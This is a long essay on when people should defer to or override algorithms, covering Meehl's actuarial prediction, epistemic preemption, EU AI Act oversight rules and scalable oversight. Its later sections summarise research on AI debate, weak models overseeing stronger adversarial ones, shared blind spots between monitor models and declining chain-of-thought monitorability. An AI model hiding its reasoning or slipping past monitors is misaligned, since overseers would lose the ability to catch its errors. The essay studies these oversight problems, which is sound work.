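Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will relapse. A forecaster gives each patient a probability of relapse, p, and pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between p and what happens, counting a relapse as 1 and no relapse as 0. The average penalty is

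0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

which is lowest when p = 0.3, the actual rate of relapse in the group. It is then 0.21, whereas a forecast of 0.5 for everybody would cost 0.25. The same holds for every other group of patients with matching records. So if the future resembles the past, nobody can beat a table of past rates by thinking harder about the same records. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of a scoring rule already fixes the best way to predict.

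Recht also calls the game rigged, which is a fair description but a less damaging criticism than it sounds. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and is told that she is unique and shouldn't want to be a statistic. She would be right to find another surgeon. Recht makes a stronger point when he questions the assumption that the future resembles the past. Formulas become outdated, and medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years.

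The proof also does not establish what should go into the record. In a 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, many of the 30 items in the formula were psychiatrists' impressions of the patients. The formula correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists' overall prognosis correctly identified 52 per cent. People can therefore be good at noticing relevant details and still be worse than a formula at combining them.

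### The broken leg

Clinicians objected that they notice decisive facts that no formula includes. Meehl had raised this point himself, with a now-famous example. A sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and it would be absurd to stick to 84 per cent. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the system's inputs leave out. Each such fact may be too rare to be worth adding to a formula, but Grove and Meehl concede that there are many such facts, which together could affect a sizable group of people.

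Grove and Meehl deny that this helps clinicians much. Anyone can see a hip cast and knows that it will keep someone from going out for the evening. A parole board can be much less sure that a prisoner has changed, or that its impression of him predicts what he will do after release. Grove and Meehl also argue from arithmetic. The clinician and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they overrode the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall. The studies show that they aren't.

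Grove and Meehl go on to admit that that argument is too quick. In many disagreements, the clinician has no special fact and has weighted the same facts poorly or inconsistently. The resulting errors could hide a small number of excellent overrides. Grove and Meehl advised following the formula by default and setting a high threshold for overriding it, but they knew of no study that had tested whether overrides above such a threshold improve predictions.

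A broken leg was easy to recognise with Burgess's tally, because anyone could read through the 21 items and see that a fact was missing. It is harder with the classifier. The radiologist knows that the classifier uses only the image, so a lump that the patient's doctor has felt may count as a broken leg. It is less clear whether a shadow on the scan counts, because she can't tell whether the classifier's output already reflects it.

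### When does an override pay?

An invented example shows how good a person's judgement about when to override the machine has to be. Suppose the machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and the person 75 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30 per cent of cases. In 1,000 cases they disagree 300 times, and the machine is right in 225 of those and the person in 75.

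| What the person does in 1,000 cases | Machine's errors corrected | Machine's correct answers lost | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 100 times and is right in 60% of them | 60 | 40 | 92% |
| Overrides 100 times and is right in 40% of them | 40 | 60 | 88% |
| Overrides 100 disagreements picked at random | 25 | 75 | 85% |
| Always follows her own view | 75 | 225 | 75% |

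If she overrides the machine in a share v of all cases and is right in a share r of those overrides, joint accuracy is 0.90 + v(2r − 1). Overriding therefore helps only if she is right in more than half of her overrides. This is demanding because she is wrong in 225 of the 300 disagreements and right in only 75. To reach 92 per cent, she has to override the machine in 60 of those 75 and in only 40 of those 225. The person in the 88 per cent row also has some sense of when the machine is mistaken, since she overrides it in more than half of the disagreements where she is right and only about a quarter of those where she is wrong, but joint accuracy would be higher if she always deferred.

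Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall. If it is nine times as bad, recalling a patient whom the classifier has cleared is worthwhile as long as the radiologist is right in more than one in ten such cases. Dismissing a patient whom the classifier has flagged is worthwhile only if she is right in more than nine in ten. A sensible rule may therefore let radiologists override the classifier more readily to recall a patient than to dismiss one.

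A hospital could check how often its staff are right to override the machine by recording their overrides and the outcomes, but this would take a long time. If 60 out of 100 overrides were right, the true rate could plausibly lie between 50 and 70 per cent, so even 1,000 cases that produced 100 overrides would barely show that overriding helped.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers have asked what the less accurate party should believe, as well as what she should do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's directive replaces the reasons on which people would otherwise act. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to Anne Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski holds that when I learn what an authority believes, this replaces my own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. If the authority had believed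 the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski extends this view, called preemption, to thermometers and satellite navigation.

The best-known argument for preemption, which Lange attributes to Raz and Zagzebski, appeals to track records. If a source is reliably more accurate than I am, I will be right most often by adopting its verdicts. Mixing in my own reasons can only pull me away from those verdicts, and so towards error. Wright (2016) replies in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* that Raz's reasoning about political authority does not carry over to belief. One clear difference is that a law telling everyone to drive on the left makes it right to do so, whereas an expert's opinion does not make anything true.

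The track-record argument also doesn't show that a person should discard her own view. With the invented figures, if she weighs both answers by their records, she will reach the machine's verdict every time, because a source that is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs one that is right 75 per cent of the time. Considering her own view therefore doesn't make her less accurate, but it does change her confidence. When the two answers agree, they are right in 96 per cent of cases, and when they disagree, the machine is right in only 75 per cent. Someone who ignores her own view will be 90 per cent confident in both situations.

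Jäger (2016) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that preemption has its most serious problems in cases of agreement and in cases involving degrees of belief. Whether people count their own judgment as evidence alongside the machine's answer can affect what they do. Suppose that half of the cases have a disease, that a doctor suspects it, and that the machine's answer is no. The chance of disease is 25 per cent if her suspicion is counted as evidence and 10 per cent if it is ignored. A doctor who orders a further test whenever the chance exceeds 20 per cent would order one only if she counted her suspicion. Meehl's actuary would count it too, because patients for whom the machine's answer is no and the doctor's is yes form a group with its own disease rate, and the best forecast for a group is its rate.

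In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a better argument, which does not depend on track records alone. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the common-sense idea that two events either are simultaneous or aren't. All her experience supports the common-sense idea. But Einstein had the same everyday experience, took it into account and reasoned about it better than she can. If she adds her experience to his verdict, she counts it twice, and her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the one the evidence supports. So she should set her own reasons aside.

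Grundmann limits this argument with three conditions. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that his judgement rests on considerations outside his field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer.

The invented example does not meet the condition about evidence, because independent errors mean that the person's answer carries information that the machine's does not. Suppose instead that she works from the same material as the machine but adds random slips of her own, and is again right 75 per cent of the time. The two then disagree in about 19 per cent of cases, and the machine is right in 90 per cent of those, the same rate as when they agree. Her disagreement is therefore no evidence that the machine is wrong, and she should ignore it. Whether preemption is right for a particular person and system thus depends partly on facts,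 which a hospital could investigate by checking how often the classifier is right when its radiologists disagree with it.

### What opacity does to the objections

Lange asks whether preemption should extend to AI systems that qualify as epistemic authorities. He sees the appeal, because a good system in a narrow field does not get tired and has no career to protect. Nick Bostrom took the idea furthest. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, his principle is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Lange nevertheless rejects preemption because of three standard objections, which he thinks apply even more strongly to machines.

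One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes, and sometimes a layperson knows something the authority has overlooked. Lange fears that users will infer from a system's excellent record that its output must already reflect their own reasons. Grundmann can reply that preemption never covered reasons the authority may have missed. This is a good reply when the authority is Einstein, since Sara can safely assume that he has considered how clocks and trains behave. The radiologist can't assume the same about an opaque classifier. She knows what image went in, but not which parts of it affected the score, so she often can't tell whether the score already reflects her reasons, as preemption requires.

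Another objection is that preemption can trap people. Someone who grew up in a corrupt community has learned to treat its leaders as authorities, and if their word cancels her doubts, she has no grounds left for questioning them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who pressed this objection, also asked how a person could reject even an absurd verdict, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

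Grundmann objects that this answer brings back reasons that preemption had ruled out. He compares the patient to someone who sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it. However vivid the red is, it is no evidence that she was misinformed about the light. On his view, only reasons from outside the authority's field still count. A patient who is told to take 40,000 pills an hour can refuse because she knows, without any medical knowledge, that nobody could swallow that many. She can't refuse merely because a prescription sounds absurd, and Grundmann accepts this consequence, since Einstein's claim about simultaneity sounded absurd too.

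Lange worries that with AI, people may no longer have outside evidence to check the system against. A system that also selects what its users see can shape the material they would use to question it, and its errors lack the usual warning signs. This concern is serious for chatbots and news feeds. It matters less for the mammogram classifier, because biopsies provide an independent check on the patients it flags, though not on those it clears.

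The remaining objection is that a person who defers loses her own grounds for belief. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but does not base the belief on them is no longer justified in holding it. Grundmann replies to a related complaint that preempted reasons stay in the person's mind and may still make a verdict feel wrong, but she must not use them. Lange thinks the loss is greater with a machine, because a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque score gets no new reasons from it. A preemptionist who cares only about true belief can accept this loss, but anyone who also wants the doctor to understand her patient's illness cannot.

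These objections do not show that people should always weigh everything for themselves. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey argues against a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to one's own or replacing one's own reasons with the authority's.

### Does Lange's rule differ from preemption?

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which a system's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her own. He turns it into a rule. The user withholds or reconsiders her deference if

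1. the question lies outside the domain for which the system has proved itself,
2. there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors,
3. a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees, or
4. she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

The rule handles many cases well. Under it, the radiologist should reconsider if the scan comes from a kind of scanner that the developers never tested, or if the patient's doctor has felt a lump. But the same follows from Grundmann's theory, which also requires that the question belong to the authority's field and that the layperson have no evidence that the authority lacks. Evidence that a source is biased counts against treating it as an authority. And if two equally good authorities disagree, a preemptionist has no single verdict to put in place of her own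 reasons.

A hypothetical case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma 2026) shows how close the two positions are. A 75-year-old man with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding comes to hospital short of breath, and a scan finds a small blood clot in his lung. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor him without treatment, partly because he seems stable and has told her that he had bad experiences with these drugs. Lange's fourth condition and Grundmann's condition about unshared evidence both allow her to keep her own judgment, because the system may not have considered what the patient told her. Grundmann's theory, unlike Lange's rule, also makes an exception when more than one answer is rational. That may be so here, because clinical guidelines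 do not settle how to treat such small clots in patients who bleed easily.

The views differ in cases that trigger none of the exceptions. Suppose the classifier clears a scan in which the radiologist sees what looks like an unmistakable tumour. She has no outside information, no colleague is available, and the scanner is a familiar model. For Grundmann, how obvious the tumour looks to her carries no weight, just like the vivid red under the red light. On a true total evidence view, her impression should still count as evidence, because hospitals occasionally mix up files, classifiers occasionally fail on easy images, and a glaring conflict makes it more likely that one of these has happened. The total evidence view seems right here, but Lange's rule, as written, requires her to defer. She could avoid this only by claiming, under the fourth condition, that the classifier plausibly did not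 consider the apparent tumour. If an opaque system always permits that claim, the rule never requires anyone to defer to one.

So the "otherwise, defer" clause makes Lange's rule a form of preemption with exceptions, at least for the final verdict. The rule could still differ from preemption in how confident the person should be, but it does not mention confidence. Lange's later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, differs more clearly because it treats an output as a reason whose weight is proportional to the system's demonstrated reliability. A weight can shift gradually as the person's own evidence gets stronger, whereas under a rule with exceptions the person either defers or does not.

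However, gradual weighing requires people to combine several pieces of evidence consistently in their heads, which Meehl's clinicians did badly. For that reason, Lange's rule may be the better guide in a busy clinic, even if the total evidence view correctly describes what a perfect reasoner would believe. In that case, the exceptions most need a test of whether doctors who invoke them are right often enough.

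### When compliance becomes a duty

Even an accurate verdict can leave a patient without reasons he can discuss with his doctor. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whose position Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss, hold that a doctor has an epistemic duty to align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, and that in doing so she will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. A patient who asks why he should take a drug that frightens him is owed reasons. His doctor can tell him that the system is usually right, which is a reason, but it gives him little to discuss.

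Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, raise a different moral objection, about the doctor's position. They examine life-critical care in highly digitised workplaces, which they call artificial epistemic niches. They define a clinician's dependence on a system as harmful when she cannot critically assess its output on the spot and this implies a moral obligation to comply. She has to comply because ignoring the output would be a moral risk she could not justify at the time.

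Suppose a monitoring system recommends an urgent drug for an intensive care patient who looks stable to the doctor on the night shift. If she gives the drug and it harms him, she can say that she followed a well-tested system, but if she withholds it and he dies, she has only an impression to set against the system's record. She is hardly free to refuse, even if the hospital's rules leave the decision to her. The total evidence view would not free her either, because it governs what she believes rather than what she does. She may think the recommendation is probably wrong and still be unable to justify the risk of ignoring it.

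One reply is that if the system really is more accurate and the doctor has no time to check, complying gives the patient his best chance, and a doctor's professional standing is a poor reason to treat him worse. This seems correct as advice to the doctor at the bedside, but it doesn't answer the objection to the people who put her in that position, because they could have given her more information. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven therefore look for the remedy in the design of the workplace. For example, a hospital might display which of the patient's data the system had received, so that the doctor could see at once whether last night's allergic reaction was included, or provide a rapid blood test that does not depend on the system.

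Deference also makes it difficult to assign blame. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that people who depend on an expert system in this way are "epistemically enslaved" and not morally responsible for the accidents they cause. Rooksby (2009) disputes this in *How to be a responsible slave*. If van den Hoven was right, a hospital that leaves its doctors no justifiable way to refuse also relieves them of responsibility and has to accept it instead. Otherwise, the night doctor can be to blame for following a recommendation that she had a duty to follow.

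## Should a person always have the last word?

The night doctor had a formal right to refuse the system's recommendation, but she could not have justified using it. Many laws and ethical guidelines still require that someone in her position have the final say. If the machine is usually right, this requirement can make decisions less accurate, and its defenders have to explain what people gain in return.

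Those who think a person should always have the last word have offered three reasons: people catch the machine's errors, only people can take responsibility for a decision, and nobody should have to live under judgements they cannot contest. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all favour putting a person in charge, but they require different things of that person.

### Errors, responsibility and domination

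Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, illustrate the argument from errors with airline passengers. AI systems search booking records and public data for possible criminals, and because the result is only a probability, police officers review it before deciding whether to investigate anyone. This is worth doing only if the officers can tell good flags from bad ones. Corrêa and colleagues mention several reasons why they might not: they may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. As the arithmetic of overriding showed, a person who is wrong in most of her overrides lowers the joint accuracy, so on this argument she should lose the last word. (Lange's case for oversight, which rests on his total evidence view, is also epistemic.)

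The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that a machine cannot compensate a victim and is not deterred by the threat of a penalty. A doctor can answer for a decision without being a better diagnostician than the machine, so the argument does not seem to depend on her skill at checking the machine's work.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) complicates this argument by pointing out that most theories of moral responsibility require a person to have some causal influence on the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over her own actions. An overseer who could not have known that anything was wrong is therefore not to blame for letting it pass, and it would be unfair to give her the role so that the hospital has somebody to punish. But, as with aspirin, the people who tested the system and chose to use it can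 answer for those decisions. The argument still holds, but it requires knowledge of the system and its record more than the ability to outperform it on individual cases, and the responsible person is often not the one with the last word.

The argument from domination comes from neo-republican political philosophy, whose best-known defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, somebody dominates me if they have superior power over me and nobody can hold them to account for how they use it. A benevolent dictator still dominates his citizens, because he could change his mind and they could do nothing about it. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, applies this to a bank that uses a machine-learned risk score to decide on loans. The bank has power over the applicant because she needs the loan and only the bank can grant it. The developers also have power over her, because they chose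 the data and the acceptable rate of error. If the system is too opaque for her to find out what went wrong or get it corrected, that power is also unaccountable. The degree of domination depends on how much she needs the loan, how far the bank's power reaches and how arbitrarily the bank can use it.

In Maas's version, people use the machine to dominate others. An accurate system doesn't prevent this, because a bank with an excellent credit score but no appeals procedure still has unchecked power over applicants, like a benevolent dictator. Letting a loan officer decide doesn't prevent it either, since an applicant who depends on an officer's unexplained whim is no freer than one who depends on a score. Maas recommends external audits and systems designed so that people can contest their results.

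Letting applicants appeal a decision seldom conflicts with getting it right, because appeals are one way to find wrong entries in a file. Appeals can therefore be worth having even if most applicants would rather have a correct decision than a chance to argue about it, just as a patient with a possible tumour would certainly rather have a correct diagnosis.

Suppose the bank's score predicts defaults better than any of its loan officers can, even when they see the whole file. The argument from errors then supports letting them overrule it only in broken-leg cases. The bank still has to answer for its refusals, and a refused applicant should be able to see the reasons, correct the record and reach someone with the power to reverse the decision, but none of this requires an officer to approve every loan.

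### What counts as control

A person can approve every one of a machine's decisions and have no control over it. Philosophers noticed this in debates about autonomous weapons, where the demand for a "human in the loop" was meant to ensure that somebody would be responsible for wrongful killings. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the stricter standard of *meaningful human control*, which has two conditions:

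- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds, demonstrably, to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people.
- **Tracing.** The way the system reaches its decisions connects to the technical and moral understanding of at least some of the people who design or use it.

A weapon that keeps firing after the enemy has surrendered fails the tracking condition. A weapon fails the tracing condition if nobody involved both understands how it selects targets and appreciates what is at stake. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and the person with this understanding may be a designer or a commander.

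*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the conditions to research. Scientists have epistemic control over an instrument, method or project only if it responds to the standards of their discipline (tracking) and at least one of them can follow, in the discipline's own terms, how it produces its results (tracing). Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Biologists can compare each step with current benchmarks and explain how the final product came about. Epistemic control is a matter of degree and doesn't guarantee success. It is valuable because scientists who have it are more likely to notice when something is wrong.

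Machine learning can violate both conditions. A network may sort medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" by using non-medical information left in the picture. Ratti treats such shortcuts as failures of tracking, because nobody can establish that the output responds to anything a doctor would count as evidence. Images altered to cause errors, such as the scene with the toaster sticker, raise a problem of tracing, because the computation is so complex that people struggle to anticipate how a small change to the image will affect it.

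### Does machine learning push scientists out of the loop?

Ratti reads Humphreys's remark that computational methods push humans away from the centre of inquiry as a claim that humans lose epistemic control. As long as scientists can translate what a computer does into the terms of their own field, they can judge it by their own standards. Deep networks are hard to translate in this way. Each part of most scientific models stands for something, such as a gene or a rate of decay, but in a deep network many nodes together represent one feature, and each node helps to represent many features. Some networks also construct the features they use. A psychiatrist who helps to build a model from brain images might choose the thickness of the cortex as a feature, which she understands, but a feature constructed by the network may correspond to nothing she has a word for.

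Ratti accepts most of this but denies that Humphreys's conclusion follows. One reason is that whether opacity deprives scientists of control depends on their goal. Cancer biologists often want a mechanism, an account of which molecules act on which others to produce a tumour. To get one from a machine-learned model, they would have to match its components, and the relations between them, to biological entities and their relations. Ratti considers this impossible for the best models because they have so many features, so biologists lack control over these models when they are looking for a mechanism. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and they can control the same model when they use it for this, because they need only compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

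Ratti's other reason is that people make many consequential choices before a network learns anything. They decide what problem it should solve, which data to collect and what counts as good performance. Even "representative" can mean different things, depending on which social or technical differences between patients the data should cover. Good aims can also conflict. If the only data from a poor district are full of gaps, including them can make the dataset more representative but less complete.

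Measures of performance show how much depends on such choices. Precision, P, is the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of true positives that it finds. A common way of combining them is

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. Take two invented classifiers, one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the other with these figures reversed. If β is 1, both score 0.72. If β is 2, the classifier that finds more tumours wins by 0.82 to 0.64, and if β is 0.5, it loses by the same margin. Someone has to choose β, and no amount of opacity takes that choice away from people.

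These are good replies to the claim that scientists have lost their place altogether, but they are less useful to a scientist who has to decide whether to believe one result. Choosing β affects the balance of errors over thousands of tumours, but it does not show whether this particular tumour has been misclassified. Comparing a classifier's output with laboratory measurements can also miss the shortcuts that Ratti worries about. If every malignant sample in the comparison came from the same laboratory, a network that had learned to recognise the laboratory would pass. So scientists control classification only as long as new cases resemble the ones people have checked, which is the same limitation that computational reliabilism has.

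Ratti also describes how the tools influence scientists. Biologists have traditionally valued mechanisms, but machine-learned models are better at prediction and classification than at explanation, so biologists who adopt them tend to take up prediction and classification as goals. He concludes that scientists' control is real but partial. The available methods may change the questions a biologist asks even if she has the last word on every result.

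### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has put human oversight into law for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medicine. Article 14 concerns how companies build such systems. They have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

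- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

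An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system in operation, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

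Article 14 states that oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is mainly the argument from errors. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not mention human autonomy as a reason for oversight, although much of the literature does, and that it does not directly regulate liability for harm. The law therefore relies on the one argument that fails if overseers are bad at checking. Its provision on automation bias is also modest, since a tired radiologist can be fully aware that people tend to agree with the classifier and still agree with it.

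None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets the following dates for both articles.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
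| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Full compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The mammogram classifier would probably count as a medical device. If a private clinic installs it before August 2028 and its design never changes significantly, the Act's oversight duties may never apply to it.

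### Green's objection

Requiring a person to oversee a system can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that they wrongly assume people can perform the oversight expected of them. According to Green, most of the research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

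Requiring a human to make the final decision can make a faulty algorithm acceptable and shift the blame for its errors. A government agency may want to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or biased, for example to advise judges on whom to release before trial. The policy permits this as long as the judge makes the final decision. The judge's presence reassures the public, so the agency never has to fix the algorithm or show that it suits the task. But the judge can't reliably tell when the score is wrong. When it is, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can say the decision was the judge's, even though the judge was the least able of the three to change the algorithm.

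Green wants governments to replace oversight by individuals with oversight by institutions. He does not conclude that they should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision at all, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding an overseer would not make it permissible.

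Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests, because operators do sometimes catch automated errors and researchers are learning what helps them. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets the three conditions of responsibility above and has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Each condition rules out some familiar arrangements. An overseer with a broken stop button has no causal power, and one who isn't told what the system is doing lacks the necessary knowledge. If she has to watch a fleet of self-driving cars through long, uneventful shifts, her mind will wander, however conscientious she is.

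One method gives the person a task she can do. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has one answer, that answer stands. Otherwise the person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who choose from such a set are more accurate than people who choose freely. The method works by limiting the person's last word, which supporters of human oversight may find uncomfortable.

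This reply and Green's objection can be reconciled. The four conditions describe what oversight needs in order to work, and Green's procedure would require an agency to show that they are met. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly holds that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and that organisations should not use human involvement to deflect accountability.

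Another reply is that an overseer who rarely catches errors may still be someone to hold responsible or appeal to. But if she approves whatever the machine recommends, she fails in these roles too. Blaming her is unfair if she had no real choice, and an appeal to her can't succeed if she always confirms the score.

An official who hears appeals is better placed to override an algorithm correctly than one who reviews every case. An applicant who was refused a loan because the bank confused her with someone else knows this and has reason to say so. The official only has to recognise a fact that the algorithm lacked, which does not require a better general sense of who will default. Appeals therefore tend to pick out broken-leg cases, in which overriding is most likely to be right. They do not help people who never learn that the system has harmed them, so an agency would still need Green's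 review or regular audits to find errors that nobody contests.

Under Green's procedure, officials go on making decisions unaided while an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, and their errors and prejudices may be worse than the algorithm's. A fair review would hold their decisions to the same standard as the algorithm's. An overseer who meets all the conditions on her first day may also no longer meet them years later, if relying on the algorithm has eroded her skills.

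### When the overseer knows less than the system

A judge can at least read the file on which a risk score is based, but people increasingly have to supervise systems that work on problems they could not solve themselves, such as finding an error in a huge program or proving a new theorem. Sometimes they can still check the answer. Someone who could never have found a proof can run it through a proof checker, and someone who can't repair a boiler can tell whether the radiators are warm. Supervision is hard when a person can neither produce the answer nor recognise a good one.

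Researchers call the attempt to solve this problem *scalable oversight*. The main idea is to give the overseer AI help, for instance a system that points out flaws in another system's work or argues against its conclusions. Such help is difficult to test, because researchers can't tell whether the overseer was misled if nobody knows the right answer. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, now called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task at which an AI system is better than the participants but worse than available experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the system without the experts' help, and the experimenters use the experts' answers only to mark the results.

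Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions in specialist subjects and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed. They did considerably better than the model alone and better than they did without it. This was encouraging, but the model's errors were not deliberate attempts to mislead, and it was weak by today's standards.

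Later experiments had AI systems debate each other. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a person who had not read the story chose between them. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for judges who had no help. The structure of the task contributed to this result, because one debater was always defending the truth and the debaters could support their claims with quotations the judge knew to be genuine.

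*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested less favourable conditions, in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones that were working against them in four different games. The researchers used the results to estimate how well people could build up oversight in steps, with each system that passes inspection helping to inspect a somewhat stronger one. They measured ability on a chess-style rating scale, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten out of eleven. With a gap of that size, they put the chance of successful oversight at 51.7 per cent in a debating game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other three. The games are artificial, and real overseers could combine several safeguards. Even so, the spread suggests that success with debate is a poor guide to success with other kinds of supervision.

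An AI model that helps a person oversee another may also share its errors. Suppose an AI agent makes 50 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and a second model flags 80 per cent of the mistakes and 10 per cent of the harmless tasks. The human overseer has to look at 135 tasks, 40 of which contain real mistakes, and 10 mistakes get through. But if the two models learned from much the same data, they may have the same blind spots. If the second model misses 30 of the mistakes for this reason and flags 80 per cent of the other 20, it catches only 16, and 34 get through. The overseer then sees 111 flagged tasks instead of 135, and could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

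### Systems that are becoming harder to monitor

Supervision of this kind is already common. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a system is monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The Institute is a government research body. Developers often use one language model to review another's actions and *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they act.

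A readable chain of thought seems to partly remedy opacity, because an overseer who could not have solved a problem may still recognise a bad intention or a careless assumption in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, called this a unique opportunity, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. It urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI might change, and described how they were likely to erode unless people intervened.

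The institute has since tracked these properties in its pre-release tests of frontier models, the most capable ones. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer would therefore be less likely to find out in time if a model did go wrong, though this does not mean that the models have bad aims.

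All the arguments for keeping the machine subordinate are weaker when people can't monitor it, some more than others. An overseer who can't see what a system is doing can't correct its errors. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI also undermines accountability. People can hardly contest a decision if nobody can reconstruct how it was made. Developers could still be held accountable for releasing a system they knew they couldn't monitor, especially if outside evaluators had tested it.

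An overseer who knows less than the system can also refuse to let it act until somebody produces evidence that it is safe to do so. She doesn't need to judge the system's answers to do this, only to recognise that the evidence is missing. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its payment system can wait for the evidence, but the night doctor often can't.

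## When can a person and a machine together beat either alone?

Giving a radiologist the last word over an accurate classifier doesn't reduce accuracy if the two together make fewer mistakes than the classifier alone. The radiologist knows things that the classifier doesn't, but this doesn't guarantee that they will do better together, and a pair can even do worse than either member alone. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly when each of these outcomes happens.

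### What complementarity requires

Take a set of cases to which somebody has the right answers, and let L_H, L_M and L_T be the average losses of the person alone, the machine alone and the team. (As before, a higher loss means a worse answer.) The team achieves complementarity on those cases if

L_T < min(L_H, L_M)

which means that it has to beat the better of its two members. A team that beats the radiologist but not the classifier may still improve on what the hospital had before, as Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) point out in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. But the hospital would then make even fewer errors by letting the classifier read the scans alone.

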